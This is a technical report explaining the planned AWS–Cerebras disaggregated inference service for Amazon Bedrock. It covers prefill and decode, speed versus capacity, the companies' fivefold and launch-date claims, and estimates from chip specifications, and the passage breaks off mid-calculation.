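# The AWS and Cerebras fast-inference service for Amazon Bedrock

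## How a language model answers a request, and the parts of the service

On 13 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Cerebras Systems, a Californian chipmaker, announced a service that will run AI models unusually fast inside AWS data centers. Amazon's Trainium chips will process each customer's prompt, and Cerebras machines will generate the answer. In August Cerebras (2026) told investors that it expected this split service to reach Amazon Bedrock, the AWS product that sells access to AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Neither company had announced a launch by early December, so most of the evidence about the service comes from its components and from similar systems.

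*Inference* means running a trained model, as opposed to training, which first fits the model to its data. The new service is based on the fact that reading a prompt and writing an answer, both parts of inference, put very different loads on a computer.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer pastes a long file into a coding assistant and asks why a test fails. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of one, often only a few characters long. In this example, the prompt is 5,000 tokens long and the answer will be 1,000.

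A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this well, it has to relate tokens to one another, such as a variable in the last line of the file to its definition in the first. So in each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras’ wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026) describes these in lay terms as helping the model determine which parts of a prompt matter and which it can discount.

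The layer computes a weighted average of the tokens' values. For the token at position *t*, it compares that token's query *q*ₜ with the key *k*ᵢ of each token *i* up to and including *t*. It gives token *i* a weight proportional to exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights sum to one. It then multiplies each value *v*ᵢ by its weight and adds up the results, so tokens whose keys match the query more closely contribute more.

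A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the machine can compute them once and keep them in the KV cache (for keys and values). The cache grows with every token and serves as the model's working memory for a single request.

Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. All 5,000 prompt tokens are available from the start, so the chip can read a layer's weights from memory and apply them to thousands of tokens at once. The speed of prefill depends mostly on how much arithmetic the chip can do per second. At the end of prefill, the model also has its probabilities for the first token of the answer.

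During decode, the model writes the answer and can no longer process tokens in parallel. It picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and computes probabilities for the next one. If the answer so far is "The test fails because", the next word might be "the" or "line", and the word after that depends on which one the model picked. The model therefore cannot start on token 501 until it has picked token 500. After the first token, the programmer's 1,000-token answer takes 999 more passes through the model, one after another.

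Each pass does only one token's worth of arithmetic for this user, but the chip has to read the weights and the KV cache again. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so Cerebras (2026) overstates the reading they need when its announcement of the AWS deal describes fetching the entire model from memory for every token. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion at a time, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Even 55 billion weights per token is a lot to read for very little calculation, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, usually limits decode speed.

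Engineers can partly get around the one-at-a-time rule by having a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead. Because the drafted tokens already exist, the large model can check them all in parallel in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. This reduces the number of passes, but they still have to run one after another.

### The parts of the service

AWS rents computers, storage and software in its data centers to other organisations, and is the world's largest provider of such infrastructure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. Through Bedrock, its customers can use models from Amazon and other developers without running any hardware themselves. A customer's program sends a prompt and gets text back. All the models share the same billing and record-keeping. When AWS widened access to OpenAI's models on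 Bedrock in August 2026, for example, it recorded their use in the same logs and cost reports as everything else (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). In the new service, Bedrock receives the requests and returns the answers. Amazon (2026) promised that the Cerebras machines would operate with the same security and isolation as the rest of AWS.

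Trainium is an AI chip designed by Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip group. Amazon offers it for training and inference, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it for both. In the split service, Trainium does only the prefill, which suits a chip with a lot of arithmetic power. Amazon now also has its own decode chip, Trainium3SR, which AWS put into limited preview on 1 December 2026, as Dotson reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026).

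Cerebras builds its chip, the WSE-3, from a whole silicon wafer, which other chipmakers cut into many chips. Its size gives it room for far more SRAM, which is memory on the chip itself, right next to the circuits that use it. Most large AI chips keep a model's weights in HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which sits in stacks beside the chip, so the weights have to travel to the circuits. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip of ordinary size can hold only a little. The CS-3 is the complete machine, a water-cooled box about the size of a mini-fridge that holds one WSE-3 along with external memory and network equipment. In the split service, the CS-3 does only decode.

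The Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's low-latency network interface for servers in its data centers, carries the KV cache from the Trainium servers to the CS-3. Data moving between chips in different servers normally passes through each server's operating system, which adds delay. EFA bypasses the operating system and also works around network congestion. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a speech in which Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, called it "our proprietary Elastic Fabric Adapter networking."

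The machines in the service run models, and Nova is Amazon's own family of models. AWS plans to offer Nova and leading open models on Cerebras hardware. Open models are those whose developers publish the weights for others to use.

### One machine or two

In aggregated inference, the same machines run prefill and decode. A CS-3 can do both on its own, filling the KV cache from the prompt and using it to generate the answer, so the cache doesn't have to move to a different kind of machine. AWS and Cerebras intend to offer aggregated inference as well as the version that splits prefill and decode between two kinds of machine.

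In disaggregated inference, the two stages run on separate machines. The programmer's request would arrive at Bedrock and go to a group of Trainium servers, which process the 5,000 prompt tokens and produce the KV cache. The servers send the cache over EFA to a CS-3. The CS-3 generates the answer token by token, adding each new token's keys and values to its copy of the cache, and the text returns to the programmer through Bedrock. The Trainium servers and the CS-3 both need the model's weights, because each stage runs its tokens through every layer.

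*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) lists the software that Cerebras supplies to partners for this split. AWS is among the partners with early access. One program assigns requests to prefill and decode machines and monitors the machines' health. A second program runs the prefill, and a third runs the decode. An interface moves the cache directly from the prefill machine's memory to the decode machine's memory.

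In this arrangement, the answer has to wait for a transfer over a network. A slow transfer delays the answer however fast the chips are at either end. Cerebras and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a design of the same type on 1 December 2026, with Nvidia's machines in place of Trainium. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) notes that the network is on the critical path in that version.

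### Speed and capacity

In this report, *speed* means the output tokens per second that one user receives, and *capacity* means the total output tokens per second that a given amount of hardware or power produces for all users. The two are often confused because people use "fast" and "throughput" loosely about these machines. Programmers notice speed, but the company paying for the data center cares at least as much about capacity, which determines how many programmers it can serve.

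Speed per user and total capacity can move in opposite directions. During decode, a machine can serve several users in one pass, reading the weights once for all of them. Suppose a pass for one user takes one millisecond. Speed and capacity are then both 1,000 tokens per second. If twenty users share each pass, it takes longer because the chip must read a separate KV cache for each user. If it takes two milliseconds, each user gets 500 tokens per second, while the machine produces 10,000 in total.

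Running prefill and decode on separate machines can raise capacity without changing how fast each user's answer is written. In a simplified example, a machine serving ten users at a time spends four seconds reading their prompts (prefill), then one second writing all ten answers of 1,000 tokens each (decode). It writes 10,000 tokens every five seconds, so its capacity is 2,000 tokens per second. If a second machine that can read ten prompts in one second takes over prefill, the first machine can write all the time. Capacity rises to 10,000 tokens per second, but each user's answer is still written at 1,000 tokens per second.

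| Arrangement | Speed for each user | Capacity in total | Capacity per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine runs both stages | 1,000 tokens per second | 2,000 tokens per second | 2,000 tokens per second |
| One machine for prefill, one for decode | 1,000 tokens per second | 10,000 tokens per second | 5,000 tokens per second |

Total capacity has risen fivefold, but the text appears no faster for any user. The wait before the first word is shorter because prefill now takes one second instead of four, although sending the cache adds some time. This wait is separate from both capacity and speed as defined here.

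The last column matters because the second machine also costs money and uses electricity. If it costs as much and uses as much electricity as the first, the real gain is two and a half times, not five. All of that gain comes from the second machine being faster at prefill. A copy of the first machine would need four seconds to prefill each group of prompts, leaving the decode machine idle for three of those seconds. The pair would then produce 1,250 tokens per second per machine, which is worse than not splitting the work.

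The gain also depends on what customers ask for. If the answers in the example grow from 1,000 tokens to 4,000 and the prompts stay the same, a machine running both stages spends four seconds reading and four writing, and reaches 5,000 tokens per second. The split pair still reaches 5,000 per machine, because its prefill half is idle most of the time. The split then has no advantage, and with even longer answers it does worse than machines running both stages. Cerebras gave customers similar advice in March, saying that the split suits large, stable workloads, while aggregated machines are still better for a mix of requests with differing proportions of reading and writing.

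A machine can spend four-fifths of its time on prefill, even though Amazon describes decode as typically the larger part of inference time, because the balance depends on the machine. If a server needs one second for prefill and nine for decode, decode takes most of the time. If decode becomes ten times faster and prefill stays the same, prefill takes more than half of the total. Speeding up decode therefore increases the share of time a machine spends on prefill, and so increases the benefit of moving prefill to other hardware.

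Cerebras reports that in November 2026 it moved prefill for one model in its own cloud from its CS-3 systems to AMD graphics chips. Talpade says this gave five times the output per megawatt with no loss of speed. The gain was only in capacity, and AWS will use a different prefill chip.

Cerebras wrote on 13 March that the design with Trainium would deliver five times more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint. SiliconANGLE confused this capacity with speed when it reported the news that afternoon, telling readers to expect models to generate output five times faster.

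## What the companies promised in March 2026 and what had been delivered by December

AWS and Cerebras announced two services on 13 March, and the fivefold figure applies to only one of them. The simpler, aggregated service uses only CS-3 systems in AWS data centers to run leading open models and Amazon's Nova models. The other service, the split system, also uses Trainium.

Cerebras's blog post began with the simpler service, in which a CS-3 handles whole requests, and introduced the split system as a further project. The joint press release, as Amazon published it, opens with the split system, due "in the coming months", then adds one sentence on open models and Nova, which AWS would offer on Cerebras hardware "later this year". Read literally, this means the harder service would arrive first. The simpler one needs no second kind of chip and no cache transfer, and Cerebras was already selling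 that kind of inference from its own cloud. The release also leaves it unclear which models the split system would run at launch if the open models and Nova were to come later.

Apart from the Nova family, neither document names a model that customers would get, and neither gives a price, an AWS region or a number of machines. Both companies declined to disclose the size of the deal, according to Reuters' *Cerebras Systems, Amazon strike deal to offer Cerebras AI chips* (2026). *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum, says that AWS would sell the combined system as a premium tier within Bedrock, and that customers would need no new type of server or separate programming interface. A company already using Bedrock would presumably choose a faster, more expensive version of a model and change little else.

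Cerebras did not recommend the split to everyone. James Wang, its director of product marketing, whom SiliconANGLE credits with the post, wrote that most customers have mixed workloads, which suit aggregated machines. He expected most of them to want both versions and to send each workload to the one that suited it.

The reason is that AWS has to decide in advance how many Trainium servers to install for each CS-3, and when the mix of requests changes, one or the other sits idle. But Wang was writing about individual customers. On Bedrock, AWS would run the machines and could pool requests from many customers. Changes in their demand might partly cancel out, so total traffic to a popular model could be steadier than any one customer's. The split might then suit more of Bedrock's traffic than Wang's remark suggests.

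It is harder to say how much the split helps agentic coding, in which an AI agent writes and tests code largely by itself. Cerebras built its case for fast inference around this kind of work, and estimates that it generates about 15 times as many tokens per query as ordinary chat. Longer answers alone weaken the case for a split, but coding agents also read whole files and test results, which makes their prompts long. The benefit depends on the balance between prompt and output length, and Cerebras gave a figure only for output.

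### What "five times" means

Cerebras used the figure three times in its March post, always for an amount of output: "high-speed token capacity", "capacity for high-speed inference" and "high-speed token volume". In the joint press release, the companies gave no such number and promised only "dramatically higher capacity for fast output tokens".

Under Cerebras's claim, the split lets AWS serve five times as many people from the same amount of hardware. A user who gets 2,000 tokens per second from a CS-3 working alone would still get 2,000, and would benefit only indirectly, through lower prices or less waiting at busy times. SiliconANGLE misreported the claim as five times faster output, which would give that user 10,000 tokens per second.

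Cerebras did not define "hardware footprint", which could mean floor space or the number of racks. It has also changed the unit since.

| Date in 2026 | Prefill chip | Cerebras's claim | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Trainium | 5 times the high-speed token capacity | "hardware footprint" |
| 12 August | AMD | up to 5 times the throughput | no unit given |
| 12 August | not named, for Bedrock | "the same 5x throughput benefits" | no unit given |
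| 17 November | AMD | 5 times the throughput | megawatt |

Only the November figure comes from a system in service. The March figure was a forecast, because the companies were still building the Trainium version, and the post does not explain how Cerebras arrived at it. Gains per megawatt and per square meter are also not interchangeable. The gain per megawatt will be larger if the prefill servers draw less power for their size than a CS-3 does.

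The March version is demanding, because the Trainium servers have to fit into the same footprint as everything else. Let *d* be the share of its time that a CS-3 working alone spends on decode, and let *f* be the share of the footprint that Trainium takes up in the split system. A room full of CS-3s working alone produces a fraction *d* of what it would if every machine decoded all the time. In the split system only 1 − *f* of the room holds CS-3s, but those machines do decode all the time, as long as Trainium keeps them supplied. So

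gain in capacity = (1 − *f*) / *d*

For a fivefold gain, *d* has to be (1 − *f*)/5. A CS-3 working alone would have to spend 80% of its time on prefill even if Trainium took up no room, 85% if Trainium filled a quarter of the room, and 90% if it filled half.

Such shares are plausible for long prompts on a machine that decodes as fast as the CS-3. A CS-3 that no longer does prefill may also have memory for more users' caches. It could then serve more people in each pass, which would make a fivefold gain easier to reach. But the gain depends as much on the workload as on the machines, and a customer who sends short prompts and wants long answers would contribute little to it.

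### How fast the service was supposed to be

AWS and Cerebras each promised roughly a tenfold increase in speed. David Brown, an AWS vice president responsible for computing and machine-learning services, said the result would be "an order of magnitude faster and higher performance than what's available today". Cerebras wrote that the CS-3 would generate thousands of output tokens per second, compared with hundreds on GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models.

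Both depend on how quickly the CS-3 decodes, and it decodes just as fast without Trainium. In March Cerebras was already running customers' models at up to 3,000 tokens per second. The simpler service could therefore deliver the promised speed by itself, and the split would add capacity. Because Cerebras already offered that speed, Brown's "what's available today" cannot have included Cerebras's own cloud. He most likely meant the models then on Bedrock.

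If so, the standard has moved. Amazon's new model, Ergo, runs on Bedrock at over 400 tokens per second with Trainium3 chips alone, according to *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026). Dotson puts similar models at under 200 tokens per second. Ten times that is under 2,000, which Cerebras had already passed in March with some models. Ten times Ergo's speed is over 4,000, more than the highest figure Cerebras gave at the time.

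Speed also varies a great deal with the model. In August, Cerebras reported 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new frontier model from OpenAI. That is fast, but a Bedrock customer who expects thousands of tokens per second will need to know which models AWS runs on the Cerebras machines.

### What "exclusively" could mean

Both companies describe AWS as the first cloud provider for Cerebras's disaggregated inference, but their copies of the press release differ on availability. In Amazon's copy, the system is "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". In the copy on Cerebras's investor site, it is "available soon through Amazon Bedrock" (Cerebras, 2026).

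The text that Cerebras (2026) published on Business Wire, a press-release distribution service, also includes "exclusively", so Amazon did not simply add the word to its own copy. Only the investor copy omits it. That copy is dated 13 March and has no correction note, so it is impossible to tell whether Cerebras changed the wording later or posted a different draft. Investors had reason to care about the difference, because a promise to sell its newest system through a single cloud would have limited Cerebras's market. SiliconANGLE reported at the time that people expected the company to file for a stock-market listing as early as the second quarter.

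Read broadly, "exclusively" would mean that Cerebras offered disaggregated inference only through Bedrock. By November that was untrue. Cerebras had put a split system with AMD chips into its own cloud, and Talpade named Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as early-access partners alongside AWS. "First cloud provider" was also doubtful, since Cerebras's own cloud ran a split system before Bedrock did.

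The word may still have a narrower meaning. It may cover only the combination of Trainium and CS-3, which would barely restrict Cerebras because Amazon decides who gets Trainium anyway. Or it may mean that AWS customers would call a model through Bedrock and could not rent a CS-3 directly, as they rent other servers from AWS. This second meaning seems the most likely, and it fits Futurum's remark that there would be no new type of server to rent.

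AWS may also have wanted protection against other large cloud providers, perhaps for a limited time. Cerebras has since signed deals with Oracle and Microsoft (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Those deals rule out a general ban on selling to AWS's competitors, but they don't settle whether Cerebras may supply them with split systems. Cerebras gave few details of the Microsoft agreement. Any binding restriction would be in the term sheet between Cerebras and AWS, whose contents can't be reliably inferred from a press release.

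### How the launch date moved

AWS and Cerebras gave inconsistent dates from the first day. In the press release they promised a launch "in the next couple of months", or by about mid-May. On the same day Reuters, which had put questions to Amazon, reported that the service would come online in the second half of 2026, and Futurum gave the same period. The press release gives the early date for the split service and a later one for the simpler service.

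Amazon promoted its schedule as an advantage over Nvidia's. Analysts expected Nvidia to announce its own split design the following week, combining its GPUs with chips from the startup Groq. Amazon told Reuters that the timeline for Nvidia's pairing "remains unclear", while its own Trainium3 program was "just months away from running production workloads".

On 12 August, in its second-quarter results, Cerebras said it expected to bring disaggregated inference to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027. It listed the new date among its achievements for the quarter, in an item that began "Deepened our partnership with AWS". The delay is between seven and a half and ten and a half months if counted from the middle of May, and at most three months if counted from the end of 2026, the last date consistent with what Reuters reported.

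Managers repeated the date on a call with analysts that day, five months after the announcement. *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, reports that they also said Cerebras's $25.4 billion of contracted future revenue included no orders from AWS.

Cerebras did meet the target for its other split system, which uses AMD chips. In its August results it said the system would be in production in the fourth quarter, and it was by mid-November. The decode software and the software for moving the KV cache were therefore working with at least one other company's chips. Much of the remaining work was probably on AWS's side: running prefill on Trainium, sending the cache over EFA, and integrating the system into Bedrock.

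Talpade describes two ways for a partner to do this. A partner in a hurry can take all of Cerebras's software, including a prefill program based on existing open-source tools. One that wants more control can take only the decode part and connect it to its own prefill software. For this second route, Cerebras supplies an imitation decode machine so that engineers can test their prefill software before they have a real CS-3. The second route is the natural one for AWS, which has its own chip, network and service for receiving requests, but Talpade doesn't specify which it took. Early access gave AWS the means to build its service, but Bedrock's customers could not yet use it.

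The main news in Cerebras's third-quarter results of 12 November was the Microsoft deal. Wheatley mentioned AWS as one of Cerebras's newly signed customers. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, expected revenue from Microsoft to begin in the first quarter of 2027, when the split service is also due on Bedrock.

AWS's yearly conference, re:Invent, ran in Las Vegas from 30 November to 4 December. It would have been an obvious occasion to launch the service, but there was no sign of it, even as a preview. AWS did introduce its own split system there, Trainium3SR, which uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new Amazon chip with SRAM, in place of Cerebras's CS-3, for decode. Dotson reported that Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second on Trainium3SR. AWS plans to add capacity over the next few months, so Bedrock may get fast decode from Amazon's chip and from Cerebras's at about the same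 time.

### The simpler service and the AWS Marketplace listing

In March 2026, AWS promised to offer open models and Nova on Cerebras hardware "later this year". In early December there was no sign that it had done so or published a list of models, regions or prices, though it still had a few weeks to deliver on time.

The August call gives some reason to expect this service in 2027 as well. Cerebras's written results gave the first quarter of 2027 as the date for disaggregated inference specifically, while 杨's account of the call applies that date to Cerebras's fast inference service on Bedrock in general. If that is accurate, the simpler service may not arrive before the disaggregated one. But his account is a journalist's summary of a long call, and he may not have had the distinction in mind.

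AWS customers can already buy fast inference from Cerebras through AWS Marketplace, an offering that is easy to mistake for the new service. Marketplace is where AWS customers buy other companies' software and pay for it through their AWS accounts, and Cerebras (2025) announced in July 2025 that its Inference Cloud was available there. The listing, AWS's *Cerebras Fast Inference Cloud*, advertises open models, including Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at more than 2,500 tokens per second. Customers pay one dollar for ten million "consumption units", and some models use units faster than others.

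AWS handles the billing, but the models run in Cerebras's cloud, even though the listing is labeled "Deployed on AWS." The CS-3s cannot have been in AWS data centers when the listing began, because Futurum describes the March 2026 deal, eight months later, as the first time a major cloud company had hosted Cerebras hardware. Programs that use the listing call Cerebras's interface, and customers who need technical help contact Cerebras. One customer in quantitative finance, who had used Bedrock before, wrote in a December 2025 review that "the integration within AWS Bedrock" needed improvement.

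The planned service would provide that integration and keep requests on machines inside AWS data centers, behind the same security system as AWS's other servers. This matters most to organisations with strict rules about where their data may go. Feldman told Reuters that AWS's customers include the largest banks in the world. A bank that has approved AWS for confidential documents may still have to approve Cerebras separately before it can use the Marketplace version.

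## Calculations from the chips' specifications

Nobody outside AWS and Cerebras can measure the split service's speed yet, but both companies already use its chips elsewhere, and most of the chips' specifications are public. The public specifications are enough to work out why the companies want to divide the work and what kind of traffic would produce a fivefold gain in capacity.

### The chips

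Chipmakers measure arithmetic speed in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. At 8 bits, a weight takes up one byte, half as much as at 16 bits. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2.5 petaflops for one chip at 8 bits, and 144 GB of HBM with 4.9 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth. At 16 bits, the chip reaches 0.67 petaflops, about the same as the previous generation.

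AWS has not published Trainium3's power consumption, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, leaves that entry blank. According to DatacenterDynamics, AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman hinted in 2024 that the next Trainium would use more than 1,000 watts when he said it would need liquid cooling. This is weak evidence, because Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, expected most of the chips deployed in 2026 to sit in air-cooled racks. The calculations below assume 1 kilowatt per chip.

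In the prospectus for its stock-market listing in May 2026, Cerebras says the WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, or 21,000 TB/s. The company also advertises 125 petaflops. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) divides that by eight, because the advertised figure assumes that seven out of eight multiplications involve a zero and that the chip can skip them. Ordinary models contain far fewer zeros, so the fairer figure is 15.6 petaflops, at both 8 and 16 bits.

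Published figures for the CS-3's power range from 23 to 27 kilowatts. The highest comes from Cerebras, and *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for the wafer, uses it in its comparisons. For Nvidia, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists the B200, which Cerebras chose for comparison in its prospectus. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) lists the newer Rubin and estimates its power.

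| | Trainium3 | WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute at 8 bits (petaflops) | 2.5 | 15.6 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Memory | 144 GB HBM | 44 GB SRAM | 192 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.9 | 21,000 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | unpublished, assumed 1 | 27 for the whole CS-3 | 1.2 | about 1.8 |
| Source | AWS | Cerebras; Xie, Nanos and colleagues; He, Xu and colleagues | Tom's Hardware | *Should You Split Decode?* |

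The WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. Cerebras's *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) puts the "effective" advantage at 1,000 to 2,000 times. Talpade gives 5,400 times for Nvidia's GB300. The GB300's memory is no faster than the B200's, and the figure fits only Cerebras's newer machine, the CS-4. SiliconANGLE reported the WSE-3's memory bandwidth as 27 petabytes per second, but that is the speed of the network between its cores.

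The calculations here use the CS-3 because AWS and Cerebras named that machine in March 2026. Cerebras revealed the CS-4 in August 2026. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that it runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed, which doubles arithmetic and bandwidth and nearly doubles the power per wafer. StorageReview lists three wafers per system, still with 44 GB each. Since the CS-4 speeds up prefill and decode by about the same factor, the balance between them should be similar.

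Trainium3 offers about 2.5 petaflops of 8-bit compute per kilowatt, compared with about 0.6 for the CS-3. The CS-3 offers nearly 800 TB/s of memory bandwidth per kilowatt, compared with 4.9 TB/s for Trainium3. These differences are the main reason to give each machine a different job.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. To process one token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per weight. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, so the intensity is two operations per byte. If the chip reads each weight once and applies it to *n* tokens, the intensity rises to 2*n*.

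During decode for a single user, *n* is 1 and the intensity is 2. During prefill of a 10,000-token prompt, it is 20,000 if one counts only the reading of weights. Xie, Nanos and colleagues use a fuller formula that also counts reading the inputs and writing the results. For *M* tokens, a weight matrix of *K* by *N*, and *b* bytes per number,

arithmetic intensity = 2*MNK* / [(*MK* + *KN* + *MN*)*b*]

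With 10,000 tokens and an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a typical size in a large model, this gives an intensity of about 5,800, still thousands of times that of decode.

Dividing a chip's peak compute by its memory bandwidth gives its balance point, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory at which it uses both fully. Trainium3's balance point is 514 operations per byte. Prefill performs far more operations per byte than that, so compute limits it and much of the memory bandwidth goes unused. Decode for one user performs far fewer, so memory bandwidth limits it and the chip uses only about 0.4% of its peak compute.

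A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, the chip has to read 70 GB for each token of the answer. A B200 reads 8 TB/s, so it can give one user at most about 114 tokens per second (8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB).

| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Bandwidth limit on speed for one user (tokens per second) | Users needed to reach the balance point |
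|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 514 | 70 | 257 |
| Nvidia B200 | 625 | 114 | 313 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 911 | 274 | 456 |
| WSE-3 | 0.74 | 300,000 | 1 |

These limits apply to one chip reading every weight at 8 bits. A provider can exceed them by spreading a model over several chips that read their shares at the same time, storing the weights at 4 bits, or having a small model draft tokens ahead. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, so at 8 bits a single Trainium3 could produce at most 89 tokens per second. Ergo runs at over 400, so it must use some of these methods. Storing its 1.1 trillion weights at 8 bits would alone take at least eight of the chips.

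The last column of the table shows the effect of batching, which means decoding for many users in one pass. Each user adds two operations per byte to the intensity. Up to the balance point, extra users add almost nothing to the weight reading. With several hundred users, decode would become limited by arithmetic, as prefill is.

Few services reach that point with long prompts, because the chip must also read each user's KV cache in every pass. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes about 1.6 GB at 8 bits. A B200 serving fifty such users reads 70 GB of weights and 82 GB of caches per pass, so it can complete about 53 passes per second. Each user gets 53 tokens per second, compared with 112 for a single user, while the chip's total rises from 112 to about 2,600. Its memory is full at around 74 users, far short of the 313 needed to balance computation with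 memory reading.

### What limits the wafer

The 300,000 tokens per second calculated for the WSE-3 is a theoretical limit with little practical meaning. A 70 GB model doesn't fit on one wafer, and Cerebras spreads Llama 70B over four, according to Xie, Nanos and colleagues. Using several wafers doesn't change the limit, because a token passes through them one after another and each wafer reads only its own layers.

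The wafer's arithmetic speed limits decode to fewer tokens per second than its memory bandwidth does. At full bandwidth, the wafer can perform 0.74 operations per byte read, but decode needs two even for a single user. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so 15.6 petaflops allows about 111,000 tokens per second. Strictly speaking, the usual statement that memory bandwidth limits decode therefore applies to GPUs and Trainium but not to this chip.

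Actual speeds are lower still, by a factor of a hundred or more. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 840 tokens per second for a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on the WSE-2, the previous wafer, based on a run of some of the model's layers. The WSE-2's memory bandwidth would allow about 153,000.

Much of the gap comes from communication between cores. The 21 petabytes per second is the combined bandwidth of 900,000 small memories, about 48 kilobytes each, and each core can read only its own. To multiply a token's numbers by a weight matrix, each core handles its own piece of the matrix, then the cores add up their partial results and send the totals back out. Because the cores share no memory, these messages travel from neighbor to neighbor across a grid of 762 by 1,172 cores.

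He, Xu and colleagues put the time for one broadcast at 100 to 1,000 clock cycles, and their timings imply a clock speed of about 1.1 billion cycles per second. At 300,000 tokens per second, a model with 80 layers would have about 46 cycles for each layer, fewer than the fastest broadcast takes. If each layer needed four exchanges of this kind, communication alone would limit the model to about 34,000 tokens per second at 100 cycles per exchange, and to about 3,400 at 1,000 cycles.

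Synchronization adds to this because a core can't begin the next step until the results it needs have arrived. In many recent models, the weights used also vary by token, and the cores need to receive that selection before they can send the token on. Making the selection on the host computer would require a round trip of about 7,000 cycles each time. He, Xu and colleagues found that such trips would account for 65–78% of the time per token, and built MeshRT to make the selections on the wafer.

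A layer also has too little work to keep the whole wafer busy for one user. In one of the MeshRT layouts, each layer occupies a block of 256 by 256 cores, about 7% of the wafer, and a single user's token is in only one block at a time. Spreading the layer over more cores would give each core less arithmetic, but messages would travel further.

The wafer is fully used only when other users' tokens are passing through the other blocks. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, He, Xu and colleagues measured the model's parts on two wafers and projected the speed of eight wafers run in two different ways. One would give each user 1,647 tokens per second and produce 58,000 per second in total, while the other would give each user 564 and produce 159,000 in total. Cerebras's hardware therefore has the same trade-off between speed and capacity as other companies' hardware, but at much higher speeds.

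### Prefill on Trainium3

Processing a 10,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model requires 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 operations, or 1.4 quadrillion. One Trainium3 chip at its peak would take 0.56 seconds. Comparing the tokens with one another in every layer adds roughly a tenth to that time. If the software reaches half the chip's peak, which would be a good result, the user waits about 1.2 seconds.

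AWS can shorten this time by dividing the prompt's work among several chips. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes systems of up to 144 chips. Sixteen chips working together perfectly would need less than a tenth of a second and use as much energy as one chip working for 1.2 seconds, so the number of chips affects the wait more than the electricity bill.

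A WSE-3 at its peak would finish the prompt in 0.09 seconds, six times faster than one Trainium3, but would draw 27 times the power. It would use about 2.4 kilojoules, 4.4 times Trainium3's 0.56. Trainium3's energy advantage depends on 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, Trainium3 would take 2.1 seconds and use 2.1 kilojoules, almost as much as the wafer, so the split would save little energy. Going down to 4 bits doesn't help, because Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

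Peak figures probably overstate the wafer's performance relative to GPUs. He, Xu and colleagues compared CS-3s with Nvidia's H200, an older GPU than the B200, at about equal power. When both ran for maximum output, the GPUs processed between 10 and 23 times as many prompt tokens per joule, depending on the model. The researchers assumed that GPU output grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, and they used the makers' power ratings instead of measured consumption, so the true gap may be smaller. Cerebras's own prefill software may also be better than theirs. But the WSE-3 reached under a tenth of its peak arithmetic rate in these tests, so a more conventional chip could outperform it even with a much lower peak.

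### What a fivefold gain requires

On 26 March Cerebras repeated the fivefold figure, describing it as a gain in token throughput over "an aggregated solution", and again gave no derivation. The calculation below is independent of both companies.

Let *f* now stand for the share of its time that a CS-3 working alone spends on prefill, and not for a share of floor space as in the earlier formula. With prefill chips that take up no room, that formula becomes

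gain in output per CS-3 = 1/(1 − *f*)

A fivefold gain again requires *f* = 80%.

This treats the prefill chips as free. If a CS-3 draws power *P* and the prefill chips that supply it draw *q*, then

gain per megawatt = [1/(1 − *f*)] × *P*/(*P* + *q*)

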